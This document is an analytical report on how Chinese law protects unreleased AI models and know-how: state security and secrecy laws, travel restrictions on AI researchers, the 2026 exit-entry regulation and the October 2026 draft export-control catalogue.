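Chinese laboratories are often criticised for treating safety as a matter of regulatory compliance, and there is some support for this. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* found in May 2026 that people in the industry were mainly concerned with practical matters such as chip restrictions, model filing, content compliance and copyright. *生成式AI安全白皮书* (2025), a white paper by ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, puts regulatory compliance first in its chapter on risks, ahead of data privacy and the security risks of generative AI. But Volcano Engine sells to customers who have to satisfy regulators, so the order may reflect the market more than ByteDance's research culture.

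Official bodies have not pushed companies much harder on the gravest risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a late-2025 report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it judged the risk unlikely in the near term. Version 3.0 of the TC260 framework has since given loss of control more space.

Many of the Chinese experts Geopolitechs describes think China already has a fairly complete system of AI governance, involving several agencies and layers of the industry, while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework. They ask why American officials present themselves as leaders on safety. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that China's rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, but think regulators could extend the compulsory testing before release, monitoring and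 incident response to catastrophic risks. The numerical pass marks in GB/T 45654-2025 show that regulators are willing to set technical thresholds and hold companies to them.

The reply is more convincing for testing models than for protecting their weights. A company that has registered a chatbot has staff who can build test sets, document training data and answer a regulator's questions. Adding questions about biological weapons or hacking would be a modest step. Checking who can copy a weights file takes different skills and a different kind of inspection, closer to what the police already do under the Multi-Level Protection Scheme.

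Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers maintain safety policies like those Western companies publish. In these policies, developers commit in advance to specific security measures for models that reach a given level of dangerous ability. If China adopted the proposal, the strength of protection would depend on what a model can do, whether or not it had been released, and a Chinese AI rule would cover unreleased models for the first time.

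## When does an AI company's work become a matter of state security?

A private AI developer's work can become a matter of state security in three ways. A state body may classify some of it, a foreign party may try to obtain it illegally, or an intelligence agency may want the company's help. Only classification requires a formal decision about the work, so a company may not know that its unreleased model matters to the state until an investigation begins.

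### What the four laws ask of a company

Four laws cover this ground, and none of them mentions AI.

| Law | What triggers it | What a private company must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Law, in force since July 2015 | A danger to the state's power, territory, development or other major interests | Report threats, give evidence, support the security agencies, keep state secrets | None of its own; it refers to other laws |
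| National Intelligence Law, in force since June 2017 | An intelligence agency needs help | Support, assist and cooperate, and keep the work secret | For obstruction, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution |
| Counter-Espionage Law, revised version in force since July 2023 | Espionage, or an investigation into it | Take precautions, report espionage, hand over data and evidence on request | For espionage that is not a crime, a company fine of up to 500,000 yuan, or up to five times larger illegal gains |
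| State Secrets Law, revised version in force since May 2024 | A state body classifies information | Protect it and, for certain classified work, obtain a secrecy licence | Loss of the licence, confiscated gains, or prosecution |

The National Security Law is the broadest of the relevant laws and the least enforceable. Article 24 of the National People's Congress' *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015, English text) commits the state to developing core technologies and keeping major technologies secure, which easily covers frontier AI. China Justice Observer lists the duties of companies and citizens, including reporting threats promptly and giving evidence truthfully. But Article 13 provides only that violators are liable "in accordance with the law", so a prosecutor must charge an offence defined in another statute.

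Articles 7 and 14 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) require every organisation to support intelligence work and allow the intelligence agencies to require its help, even if it has done nothing wrong. These agencies are the state security organs (the MSS and its local bureaus) and the intelligence arms of the police and the military. Their officers may enter restricted premises, question people and retrieve files without first suspecting anyone of espionage. An officer could therefore probably ask a developer for a weights file, although the law does not mention model weights. Refusal can lead to detention, and obstruction with serious consequences can bring up to three years in prison under the Criminal Law.

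The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) gives the state security organs their most detailed powers. It lets officers inspect a company's electronic equipment and programs, and seize them if the company fails to fix a security hazard. They can also obtain its documents and data. Both steps need approval from the head of a state security organ at city level or above, but not from a court. A company that refuses to hand over data faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan under the Data Security Law, and its responsible managers face fines too.

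State security organs can both impose administrative penalties on companies and investigate crimes, according to *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, a guide from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. A visit about weak security precautions could therefore become a criminal investigation without another agency getting involved.

### How the 2023 revision reaches unclassified data

The 2014 Counter-Espionage Law covered the theft of state secrets and intelligence. The 2023 revision added "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests". Pillsbury, a US law firm, says this information now has the same protection as state secrets. The law does not define "national security or interests", and it can cover data that no official has marked beforehand.

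The 2023 revision changed criminal liability less than it may seem. Article 111 of the Criminal Law already punished people who illegally supplied "intelligence" to foreign parties. In 2001, the Supreme People's Court defined intelligence as matters that affect national security and interests and that are not public or should not be, which includes unclassified material. The 2023 wording mainly lets officers use their counter-espionage powers in a wider range of cases and detain someone for up to 15 days when the conduct is not a crime.

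This part of the definition still applies only if someone steals, spies out, illegally buys or illegally provides the data, or pressures an official into betraying the state, and a foreign party is involved. An engineer who takes weights to a competitor in Hangzhou is therefore not committing espionage. If he sends them to a start-up in Singapore, he can already be charged with the trade-secret offence for foreign recipients, and the MSS could also treat the case as espionage if the model relates to national interests.

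The second charge matters because Article 111 applies regardless of the company's loss. The usual sentence is five to ten years in prison, rising to life in serious cases and death in the most serious. The national or a provincial secrecy department would first assess whether the weights were intelligence, and a court would then have to decide that they were.

The law also treats some sabotage as espionage. Article 4 covers attacks on the networks of state bodies, organisations that handle secrets, and critical information infrastructure, if the attacker works for or with a foreign spy organisation. A private training cluster might not fall into any of these categories, but the article also covers any activity by a spy organisation that endangers national security, so it would probably cover a foreign agent who ruined a major training run. It would not cover Tian Keyu's alleged sabotage at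 ByteDance, because nobody has suggested that a foreign party was behind it.

### One model, three kinds of secret

If a Chinese developer has trained a model but not released it, the weights are a **trade secret** as long as they are valuable, unknown to the public and reasonably well protected. No agency has to approve this status, and a court or SAMR checks it only if there is a dispute.

The developer then lends the model to a city government, which tests it for handling emergency calls. The government's test results and its list of the model's weaknesses may be **work secrets**. Article 64 of the 2024 State Secrets Law defines these as unclassified matters that state bodies produce or obtain in their work and whose disclosure would have some adverse effect. The government has to protect them, and its contract with the developer would probably require the developer to do the same. The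 model's weights remain the developer's trade secret.

Lawyers disagree about how broadly the term "work secrets" applies. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) finds it unclear what counts as a work secret. Geotechnopolit, in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, argues that the term has applied mainly to officials since the Civil Servant Law of 2005 and that the revision did not extend it to ordinary businesses. The law's wording supports Geotechnopolit's view of who must protect work secrets, but a developer with government customers can still end up holding them.

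Finally, a defence institute orders the developer to train a version of the model on classified documents. That version is likely to be a **state secret**, though the developer's original model is still only a trade secret. Under classification rules in force since 1 May 2025 (国家秘密定密管理规定), a body that handles already classified matters must classify any secrets that result. A model can memorise its training data, so copying the tuned weights might also copy classified text.

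| | Trade secret | Work secret | State secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company, subject to later review | The government body that holds it | An authorised classification officer |
| Who must protect it | Staff and partners, and anyone who knows it was stolen | Mainly officials, and companies by contract | Everyone |
| How long it lasts | Until it becomes public | The State Secrets Law sets no limit | Normally up to 10, 20 or 30 years, depending on its level |
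| Leak within China | Up to 10 years in prison | Mainly disciplinary action against officials | Up to 7 years in prison |
| Leak to a foreign party | Up to 15 years in prison | As for a state secret, if a court treats it as intelligence | Up to life in prison, or death in the gravest cases |

Classification would restrict the developer's systems, staff and publications. The Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) requires systems that hold state secrets to have state-approved protection and be inspected before use, and it bans people from putting secrets on ordinary systems. The employer must vet staff in classified posts, train them and have them sign secrecy undertakings. These employees need permission to go abroad, and face limits on new jobs and travel for a period after leaving those posts, as Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection*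 notes. The company could not publish the tuned weights until someone with authority declassified them.

A developer with no government customers is less likely to have its work classified, but the law allows it. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) includes secrets "concerning science and technology" among its categories. Under 2015 rules on scientific secrecy, one test is whether a leak would reduce the international competitiveness of Chinese science and technology. The weights of China's best unreleased model could meet that test. Classification still requires a formal decision, and the lists of what officials should classify circulate only among the bodies concerned.

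The 2024 revision also requires stronger protection for data that becomes a state secret when combined. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* notes that this requirement is new. The rule could affect a developer that builds a training set from many government sources, even if each file is harmless on its own.

### What designated companies have to do

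Every company in China must take precautions against espionage, and some have heavier duties because the state security organs have designated them as "key entities". The MSS's 2021 rules on counter-espionage precautions require ordinary companies to train their staff, report suspicious conduct and help officers with their work. Designated organisations must also:

- make particular departments and people responsible for counter-espionage
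- vet staff before they take up posts with access to secrets, and have them sign undertakings
- have staff who handle secrets or deal with foreigners report national-security matters to the employer
- plan precautions for exchanges and projects with foreign partners
- brief staff before trips abroad, supervise them while they are away and interview them when they return
- install protective equipment that meets the MSS's technical standards, and check their own precautions regularly

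The 2023 law gave much of this a firmer legal basis. It also requires designated organisations to check that former staff meet their obligations during any confidentiality period.

Together these duties resemble the insider-threat programme that RAND lists at SL3, but they are designed to catch foreign recruitment and do little about an employee who acts from a private grievance. The vetting rule applies only to staff with access to officially classified secrets, so a designated AI company with no classified work might have nobody to vet, even if fifty researchers could copy its best weights. The reporting rule would affect more of its staff, since AI researchers often have foreign co-authors and attend conferences abroad.

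The direct penalties for poor precautions are light. Under the National People's Congress' English text of Article 56, the state security organ can order improvements, summon a manager for a talk, issue a warning or publish criticism, but the article sets no fine.

It is not publicly clear whether any leading AI developer is a designated organisation. The state security organs choose these organisations based on factors such as industry, classified work, foreign dealings and past security incidents. They notify each one in writing but do not have to publish the list, so DeepSeek or Alibaba could be on it without outsiders knowing. Both would be plausible candidates because of their industry and foreign contacts. Reported travel limits on AI staff show official concern, but they don't establish that the employers are designated.

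### What the MSS said about AI in 2026

Minister of State Security Chen Yixin has given AI more space over the past two years. According to Concordia AI, his April 2025 essay on national security in the Party journal *Qiushi* had one paragraph on technology, and AI was the only example it named. Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) reports that his April 2026 essay in the same journal listed great-power competition over technology among six categories of threat. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) focuses on that essay's treatment of military AI. StratNews Global's *China’s Intelligence Chief Outlines Hardline Five-Year Security Plan* reports that he has also made curbing technology theft a priority for the years to 2030.

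On 8 June 2026 the ministry posted a more practical warning about "relay services", which give developers access to many AI models through one interface. These services have a market because Chinese developers want Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for coding, but neither officially supports users in mainland China (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). The ministry said that some operators lacked proper qualifications and stored user data without adequate encryption, so others could leak or sell it. It advised people to use authorised platforms.

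The notice creates no new offence, but it describes a real way for information to leak from an AI company. An engineer who pastes unreleased training code into a relay service gives a copy to an unknown middleman and probably another to a US company. Even if he only wants help with a bug, he may be infringing his employer's trade secrets.

In September, Chen devoted a whole article to AI in a magazine published by CAC. In its opening, translated in Cowhig's *2026* (2026), he calls AI a new arena for rivalry among major powers and asks officials to speed up work on a system for preventing and controlling its risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports the main proposals: a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, stronger security reviews, and faster work on laws covering AI research, development, use and oversight.

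Chen warned that foreign intelligence agencies use AI tools to gather "key national data, trade secrets and citizens' privacy", listing companies' secrets alongside the state's own data. But in China Daily's account, most of his examples concern propaganda, hacking and leaks through foreign AI products, and he does not mention model weights. The article sets out a minister's priorities, which impose no duty on companies until a law or rule adopts them.

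### The proposal to make AI leaks a national-security offence

In June 2026, Chinese officials and AI companies discussed making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law, according to one of three sources cited by Reuters on 7 July (summarised in Knobloch, *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models*). The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) led the meetings, which included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai and dealt mainly with limits on foreign access to Chinese models. Neither the government nor the three companies responded to Reuters.

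Later summaries differ on what the offence would cover. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) also describes penalties for leaking or stealing the technology, while *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the US think tank FDD, says the ministry wanted tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models. An offence that covered distillation would reach far more people than one limited to theft. FDD's version is probably a loose paraphrase, because all three accounts rely on the same Reuters report and the other two describe leaks and theft.

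The proposal does not seem to have advanced since July. Only a law can create a crime, and the legislature normally publishes a draft for comment before passing one. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a draft creating this offence. Chen called in September for faster AI legislation, which could include the offence, but China Daily's account of the call does not mention it.

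If the idea became law, it could change several things for an insider:

- The MSS might investigate a theft between two Chinese companies, which is normally a police matter.
- Prosecutors might no longer need to meet the 300,000 yuan threshold for trade-secret theft.
- A detained suspect would need the investigators' permission to see a lawyer, as in other national-security cases. Investigators could also hold the suspect outside a normal detention centre for up to six months.
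- A careless leak could become a crime if legislators copied the state-secrets offences, which cover negligence. The trade-secret offence does not.

Nothing in the reports suggests that the offence would cover sabotage.

### Do these laws deter spies or open companies to the state?

Supporters say the laws have produced results. *Numerous espionage activities thwarted since Counter-Espionage Law revision* (Liu, 2024), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that the authorities had stopped a number of foreign operations in the revised law's first year, including one by Britain's MI6. This is weak evidence of deterrence, because the newspaper has an interest in praising the law and stopping active spies does not show that the law discouraged others. The MI6 case also provides little evidence about theft from AI companies.

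Geotechnopolit defends the laws more convincingly by arguing that clear statutes are better than policies officials can change on a whim. The State Secrets Law now requires classification to be necessary and reasonable, and state bodies must review their secrets every year. Officials can face discipline for classifying too much or too little if the consequences are serious. Some of the powers that alarmed foreign companies were already in 2014 regulations.

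The Counter-Espionage Law also has safeguards. At least two officers must carry out a search or seizure and record it on video. They must keep trade secrets confidential and may use what they collect only for counter-espionage. A company can appeal against a penalty or a seizure, first to a higher authority and then in court.

Critics worry about the undefined terms. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School told NBC Chicago that individual departments might be overzealous in labelling matters work secrets. Even Geotechnopolit accepts that the term "work secrets" created more ambiguity and that businesses' concerns are valid. The Counter-Espionage Law's definition of espionage ends with "other espionage activities", so a company cannot know everything it covers.

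For AI developers, weak outside control over security agencies' access to data is a bigger problem than vague definitions. The official who approves a data request works for the agency that wants the data. The appeal rules cover penalties, compulsory measures and licensing, and a request for files may not count as any of these. Under the National Intelligence Law, officers don't need to suspect anyone of spying to request data. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* adds that the law lists the agencies' support for Party rule among its legal principles, so their tasks go beyond protecting companies.

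The text of the laws therefore supports the access reading more strongly than the public record supports deterrence. It is unclear how often the agencies use these powers on AI companies. No demands for model weights are publicly known, but a company that helps must keep the work secret, so demands could go unreported. The powers also limit how securely any Chinese developer can hold a closed model. A developer that restricts access to ten trusted employees, encrypts the file and logs every copy could still have to give a copy to officers who lawfully ask for it. The safety of that copy would then depend on the agency's security, which the developer cannot inspect.

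## How does China limit the movement of AI researchers?

Engineers can take what they know abroad without copying a file, and trade-secret and espionage laws are usually enforced only after they have passed it on. Chinese officials have tried to act earlier by controlling travel, apparently with two tools that news coverage often confuses. One is an approval system for senior AI staff, known publicly only from press reports based on unnamed sources. The other is a published State Council regulation, in force since 15 September 2026, that lets ministries ban people from leaving China if they have broken technology-export rules.

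### From advice to approval

On 28 February 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials worried that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that a foreign government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* (Asia Business Daily) cites the precedent of Meng Wanzhou of the telecoms company Huawei, whom Canada arrested in 2018 at the request of the US.

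AI researchers could still travel abroad. GZERO Media (2025) described warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang (the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek), but no official ban. According to The Asia Business Daily, however, returning travellers had to report their contacts in detail. Organisations that the MSS had designated "key entities" already had to interview staff after trips abroad.

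The press reported as early as March 2025 that DeepSeek staff were handing in their passports, but The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates the travel controls at DeepSeek to early 2026. These reports rely on unnamed sources.

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that government agencies had moved from advising on foreign travel to requiring approval for every trip abroad. The reported requirement applies to people in advanced AI work whom the agencies consider strategically important. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) names Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies affected. According to heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent*, the rule reportedly covers start-up founders as well as researchers and executives, but it was unclear how widely it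 applied within the industry. The Next Web adds that companies were asking top engineers for their passports.

China most recently extended its travel curbs to families, according to a Bloomberg report of 28 September that again relied on unnamed sources and was carried by The Business Times as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need Beijing's approval even for short trips. It isn't clear whether this applies to the families of everyone already under the curbs, and officials reportedly plan to add names over time. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several specialists about the rule for relatives, according to *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

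The 2025 account comes from one newspaper and most of the 2026 account from one news agency, so the many articles repeating them add little evidence. Still, the original reports came months apart and describe the same tightening of restrictions. No government agency is known to have published the approval rule, the criteria for deciding whom it covers, or how many people it covers.

### What an approval requirement can and can't do

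A person can lack approval to travel abroad without being under an exit ban, an official order that stops someone from leaving China. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, explain the difference for public officials, whose employers may have to approve their private trips and keep their passports. An official who ignores those rules generally faces internal consequences. Border officers can enforce a restriction only if a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified the officers.

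Private companies have weaker grounds for holding passports. The Labour Contract Law forbids employers to keep workers' identity cards or other documents when hiring them, and the Passport Law forbids anyone to withhold a passport unlawfully. A company could argue that its staff handed them over voluntarily, or that an agency told it to collect them. Researchers who demanded their passports back would have a decent legal argument, but few are likely to try, because ministries can ban them from leaving anyway.

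### The 2026 exit and entry regulation

The State Council's decree on entry and exit is dated 22 July 2026 (Mok 2026, *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*), and the government published it on 31 July. Its official aims include protecting national security and travellers' rights (Xinhua 2026, *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration*). Asia Times (2026) interpreted it more bluntly as a way to stop experienced engineers from leaking know-how. Most of the decree's 19 articles deal with other matters, such as travel warnings and visa agents.

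Article 4 matters most for AI staff. In Sinocism's translation of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), it applies to Chinese citizens who violate export-control, technology-trade or "other regulations" in ways that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. MOFCOM or another responsible ministry may then stop them from leaving China, though MOFCOM would probably decide most cases.

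Song and Guan stress that there must be a violation that carries a possible danger, and that a person's occupation or employer isn't enough. An Alibaba researcher who only wants to work in California does not meet this test, but one who has sent controlled code there might.

But Article 4 does not require a court judgment or even a fine first. The same article's ground for people who obtained travel documents by fraud or crossed the border illegally applies only after the person has been punished with administrative detention. On the technology ground, the ministry seems free to decide for itself that a violation took place.

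The regulation also sets no time limit on technology bans, so a ban under Article 4, unlike a non-compete clause, could outlast the secret it was meant to protect.

Under Article 6, the authority must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the exit ban, and how to challenge it. It can skip this if notice might affect national security or a criminal investigation. A ban meant to protect technological security could easily fall within that exception, so some people may not learn they are banned until they reach the airport.

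**Appeal.** The published rules on notice don't set up a special appeal body. Under general administrative law, a person can ask the ministry to reconsider its decision and, if that fails, either sue or ask the State Council for a final ruling. The ban normally stays in force in the meantime, and a person who wasn't given reasons for it will find it hard to challenge.

### Compared with the older powers

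Chinese law already allows the government to stop AI researchers from leaving the country. The basic statute is the National People's Congress' *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), in force since July 2013. The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law gave the state security organs more powers.

| Source of the power | Who can be stopped | Who decides | How long |
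|---|---|---|---|
| Exit and Entry Law, since 2013 | Criminal suspects and defendants | The authorities handling the case | No fixed term |
| Exit and Entry Law, since 2013 | Anyone whose departure may endanger national security or interests | A State Council department | No fixed term |
| Counter-Espionage Law, since July 2023 | Espionage suspects | State security organs at provincial level or above | No fixed term |
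| Counter-Espionage Law, since July 2023 | Anyone who may harm national security, or cause major loss to national interests, after leaving | The MSS | "A certain period" |
| 2026 regulation | People who endangered national security and interests through unlawful acts abroad | A State Council department or, after verification, a provincial government | 6 months to 3 years from return |
| 2026 regulation | People who broke technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | MOFCOM or another State Council department | No fixed term |

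The power in the second row is the broadest for stopping researchers from leaving. It depends on what might happen after the person leaves, so it requires no violation. The new technology ground doesn't cover the researcher who wants to work in California, but the 2013 law could still be used to ban them from leaving. China had reportedly already stopped the chief executive of the AI company Manus from leaving during Meta's takeover, and CISTEC (2026), a Japanese export-control centre, sees the new article as a clear legal basis for doing so.

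The new regulation therefore expands the government's power less than some headlines suggested. It explicitly links export violations to travel restrictions, and the notice rule in Article 6 should also help people banned under the older law. The rules still seem to reflect the government's priorities. Associated Press' *China to enforce exit bans to protect national security* (2026) quotes the consultancy Trivium, which called them "another indication of just how serious China is" about preventing technology transfer.

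Article 3 may affect ordinary researchers more often. It requires people to give true reasons in exit and entry applications, lets officials ask for documents and electronic data, and allows them to refuse exit to anyone who makes false statements. *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示* (陈程, 段志超 and 解石坡, 2026) lists false statements among the grounds for refusing exit that the regulation added to the 2013 law. Officers could probably stop an engineer who says he is going on holiday but is flying to a job interview, even if he has never broken an export rule.

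### What travel limits protect

Travel limits are most useful for protecting know-how in people's heads, which is hard to police through trade-secret law. They work best alongside the compartmentalisation that RAND recommends, because controlling the travel of twenty leaders protects much less if hundreds of staff can see a lab's best methods.

The limits also make recruitment and coercion harder. A foreign company can still call a researcher or open an office in China, but it can't easily move the person to its own lab. A foreign government can't arrest someone who stays in China. Extending the rule to relatives fits this logic, since a researcher is less likely to settle abroad while his spouse and children are in China. This reasoning is an inference, as Bloomberg's report gives only the general aim of keeping critical know-how from reaching the United States.

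Travel limits do little to protect model weights, because an engineer can upload them without leaving China. The limits could keep a thief within reach of Chinese police and courts. That may deter someone who plans to sell the weights and leave, but it would not deter an outside hacker or someone who never planned to leave.

Travel restrictions also do nothing to prevent sabotage. Tian Keyu's former colleagues at ByteDance accuse him only of acts inside the company. A researcher who resents losing his passport might even become a greater insider risk, although no public case shows this.

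### Could researchers leave earlier?

The travel limits give AI researchers a reason to leave China before officials consider them important enough to restrict. A graduate student is presumably free to take a job in Singapore or California, but five years later the same person may need approval for a weekend trip abroad. According to InternetUA, Bloomberg suggested in its September report that Chinese specialists with global ambitions might have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave. heise online argued in May that the rules could work against the goal of keeping AI specialists in China. Chinese researchers already abroad face a similar choice, because returning to a senior job could mean giving up free travel.

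No known published figures show whether more researchers have left, or fewer have returned, since the 2026 curbs began. Older figures from MacroPolo, a US think tank that tracked authors at the NeurIPS conference, show that the share of top AI researchers working in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022. About 47% of top researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, so many graduates of Chinese universities were still working elsewhere.

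In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's main papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and most of those with experience in the United States had returned to China. This suggests that a lab can reach the frontier largely with people trained at home, so some early departures may not hurt China much. But the returnees brought back experience that China could miss out on if others decide not to return.

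Travel restrictions probably keep some senior people in China, and there are few enough of them for officials to monitor. The harm would fall on the next generation of researchers and would take years to show up in the data. It is too early to say which effect is larger.

### Objections and the official reply

*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail report, describes alarm about the regulation outside the AI industry, among ordinary citizens and foreign businesses. One Beijing resident did not panic until social media filled with warnings about 15 September.

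蔡文軒 (2026), a political scientist at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, argues in *強化國境安全* that nothing defines endangering "national security and interests", so officials could use the rules to keep technology specialists in China. He takes the phrase from Article 10, which Song and Guan read as a list of what visa and travel agencies may not do. Even on that reading, his concern still applies, because the same undefined idea appears in Article 4 and in the older law's broadest ground for a ban.

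On the day the regulation took effect, the National Immigration Administration responded to critics by saying the rules would not affect tourism, family visits, study or business, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026). An unnamed professor at China People's Police University told the newspaper that Article 4 applies only when there is both a violation and a possible danger, and so does not target academic exchanges. The article also notes that the United States can refuse a passport, and Australia can refuse or cancel one, on national-security grounds.

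The reply fairly describes the technology ground, and many countries do restrict travel by individuals they consider dangerous. But it leaves out the older power, which can be used without any violation, and the reported approval system. If Bloomberg's sources are right, an AI executive's spouse who has broken no rule now needs permission for a short holiday.

China's travel limits are weakest under international standards where they have no published legal basis. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to leave any country. It allows limits that are necessary for national security, but the law must provide for them. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so it is not bound by the full treaty. China could at least argue that its published regulation provides a legal basis. That would be harder to argue for an unpublished list of people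 who need approval to travel, and someone on the list may have no written decision to challenge.

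## Which AI models and know-how may leave China?

Travel limits do not stop a company from sending a model abroad. The State Council's Technology Import and Export Regulations, in force since 2002, set the rules for such transfers, and MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology supply the detail in the technology export catalogue. The current catalogue, from July 2025, has no entry for large AI models, but a draft of 16 October 2026 would add them. Until the ministries adopt a final version, companies must register many transfers of the technologies in the draft.

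### How the catalogue works

Under the Regulations, any transfer of technology out of China is an export, whether it happens through trade, investment or technical cooperation. Examples include selling a patent or licensing secret know-how to a foreign company. CSET's English translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), contains a short list of prohibited technologies and a much longer list of restricted ones. Technologies on neither list can be exported freely.

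| Class | What the exporter must do | When the contract takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Nothing makes the export lawful | Never |
| Restricted | Obtain a letter of intent, then a licence | On the date of the licence |
| Free | Register the contract | When the parties conclude it |

An exporter of restricted technology must get a letter of intent from officials before it holds substantive talks or signs a contract. Officials have 30 working days to review the application for this letter. Once the contract is signed, the exporter submits it, and officials have another 15 working days to decide on the licence. The two reviews can therefore take about nine weeks, not counting the negotiations. A company that skips them can lose its gains from the deal and be fined one to five times that amount, and serious cases can lead to prosecution.

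AI entered the catalogue in August 2020, with entries restricting the export of speech synthesis, voice interfaces, software that assesses speech or marks exams, and personalised recommendations based on user data. The last entry became the best known because it gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's recommendation algorithm. Later revisions dealt mostly with other industries. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* reports that the July 2025 revision added battery and gallium technologies and dropped traditional Chinese architecture. An official could perhaps have stretched the entry on voice interfaces to cover a chatbot, but most developers could reasonably have treated a language model's weights as unrestricted.

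### From the June talks to the October draft

The first public sign of change was the July 2026 Reuters report on MOFCOM's June meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, where participants also discussed making leaks a national-security offence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the limits on foreign access under discussion extended to unreleased models. On a podcast that month, Trivium China analysts discussed how the talks could change the way Chinese companies release model weights, and described officials as weighing competitiveness against security risk.

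*“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (玉渊谭天, 2026), a later commentary from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, presents the government's side and dates the start of the drafting to the first half of 2026. Research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies assessed the proposals. Two lawyers from the firm Dacheng who took part said that the AI entries had kept changing as the industry changed, and that the published draft reflected many of the companies' requests.

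The June meetings were probably part of this drafting, since the dates fit and MOFCOM was responsible for both. If so, the outcome was milder than press reports suggested. The talks reportedly concerned cutting foreigners' access, but the draft does not restrict online access. Either the companies persuaded the ministry to drop the idea, or Reuters' sources had described one option among several.

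The result was Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026, a joint notice from the two ministries. In it, MOFCOM (商务部, 2026) proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. These additions are a draft with no legal force, and the public had until 15 November to comment on them. The notice also imposes a registration duty on companies, which took effect at once.

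### What the draft would ban

Of the 40 technologies, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted, according to MOFCOM's Q&A on the revision. The notice groups the AI entries under large models, agents (software in which a model plans a task and carries it out, often using other programs), computing clusters and information processing. Each entry's code ends in J for prohibited or X for restricted.

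Three of the AI prohibitions are known in some detail:

- Large models that a company trains on China's "core data" and then offers as a service. Core data is the highest class in the Data Security Law, above important data, and covers matters such as national security and the lifelines of the economy.
- High-performing agents built specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work.
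- Technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and keep altering it.

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) translates "core data" as "national key sensitive data". The ban would apply to a model of any size, but a company that trains on web pages and licensed text is unlikely to hold such data. The ban is more likely to affect a contractor that tunes a model on a ministry's files. The contractor's work may already be a state secret, in which case exporting it would be a crime even without the ban.

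Whether agent technology is banned depends on its use. The same technology would need only a licence if its developer had built it for office work. MOFCOM justified the ban on malicious code by saying that terrorists or other hostile groups could use it against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. The related technique of using AI to find vulnerabilities, which defenders also need, would be restricted but not banned.

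### What the draft would restrict

The entry on large models, code 266504X, matters most for frontier developers. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the draft's annex item by item, gives three thresholds. A model's technology needs a licence if the model meets any one of them:

- Its training used at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.
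- Its capability is "globally leading", which a note defines as a top-ten place on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

A model trained on important data would need a licence whatever its size.

The training threshold is 10^26 operations, or 1 followed by 26 zeros, which can be misprinted as 1026 if the superscript is lost. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, a round figure for illustration, 10,000 chips would take about 116 days to reach the threshold.

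A model can meet the draft's parameter threshold without meeting its threshold for training operations, because many large models activate only a small part of their parameters for each token (a word or word fragment). A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, a model that has 2.5 trillion parameters, activates 100 billion of them at a time, and trains on 50 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^25 operations to train. That is less than a third of the operations threshold, but the draft would still cover the model because of its parameter count.

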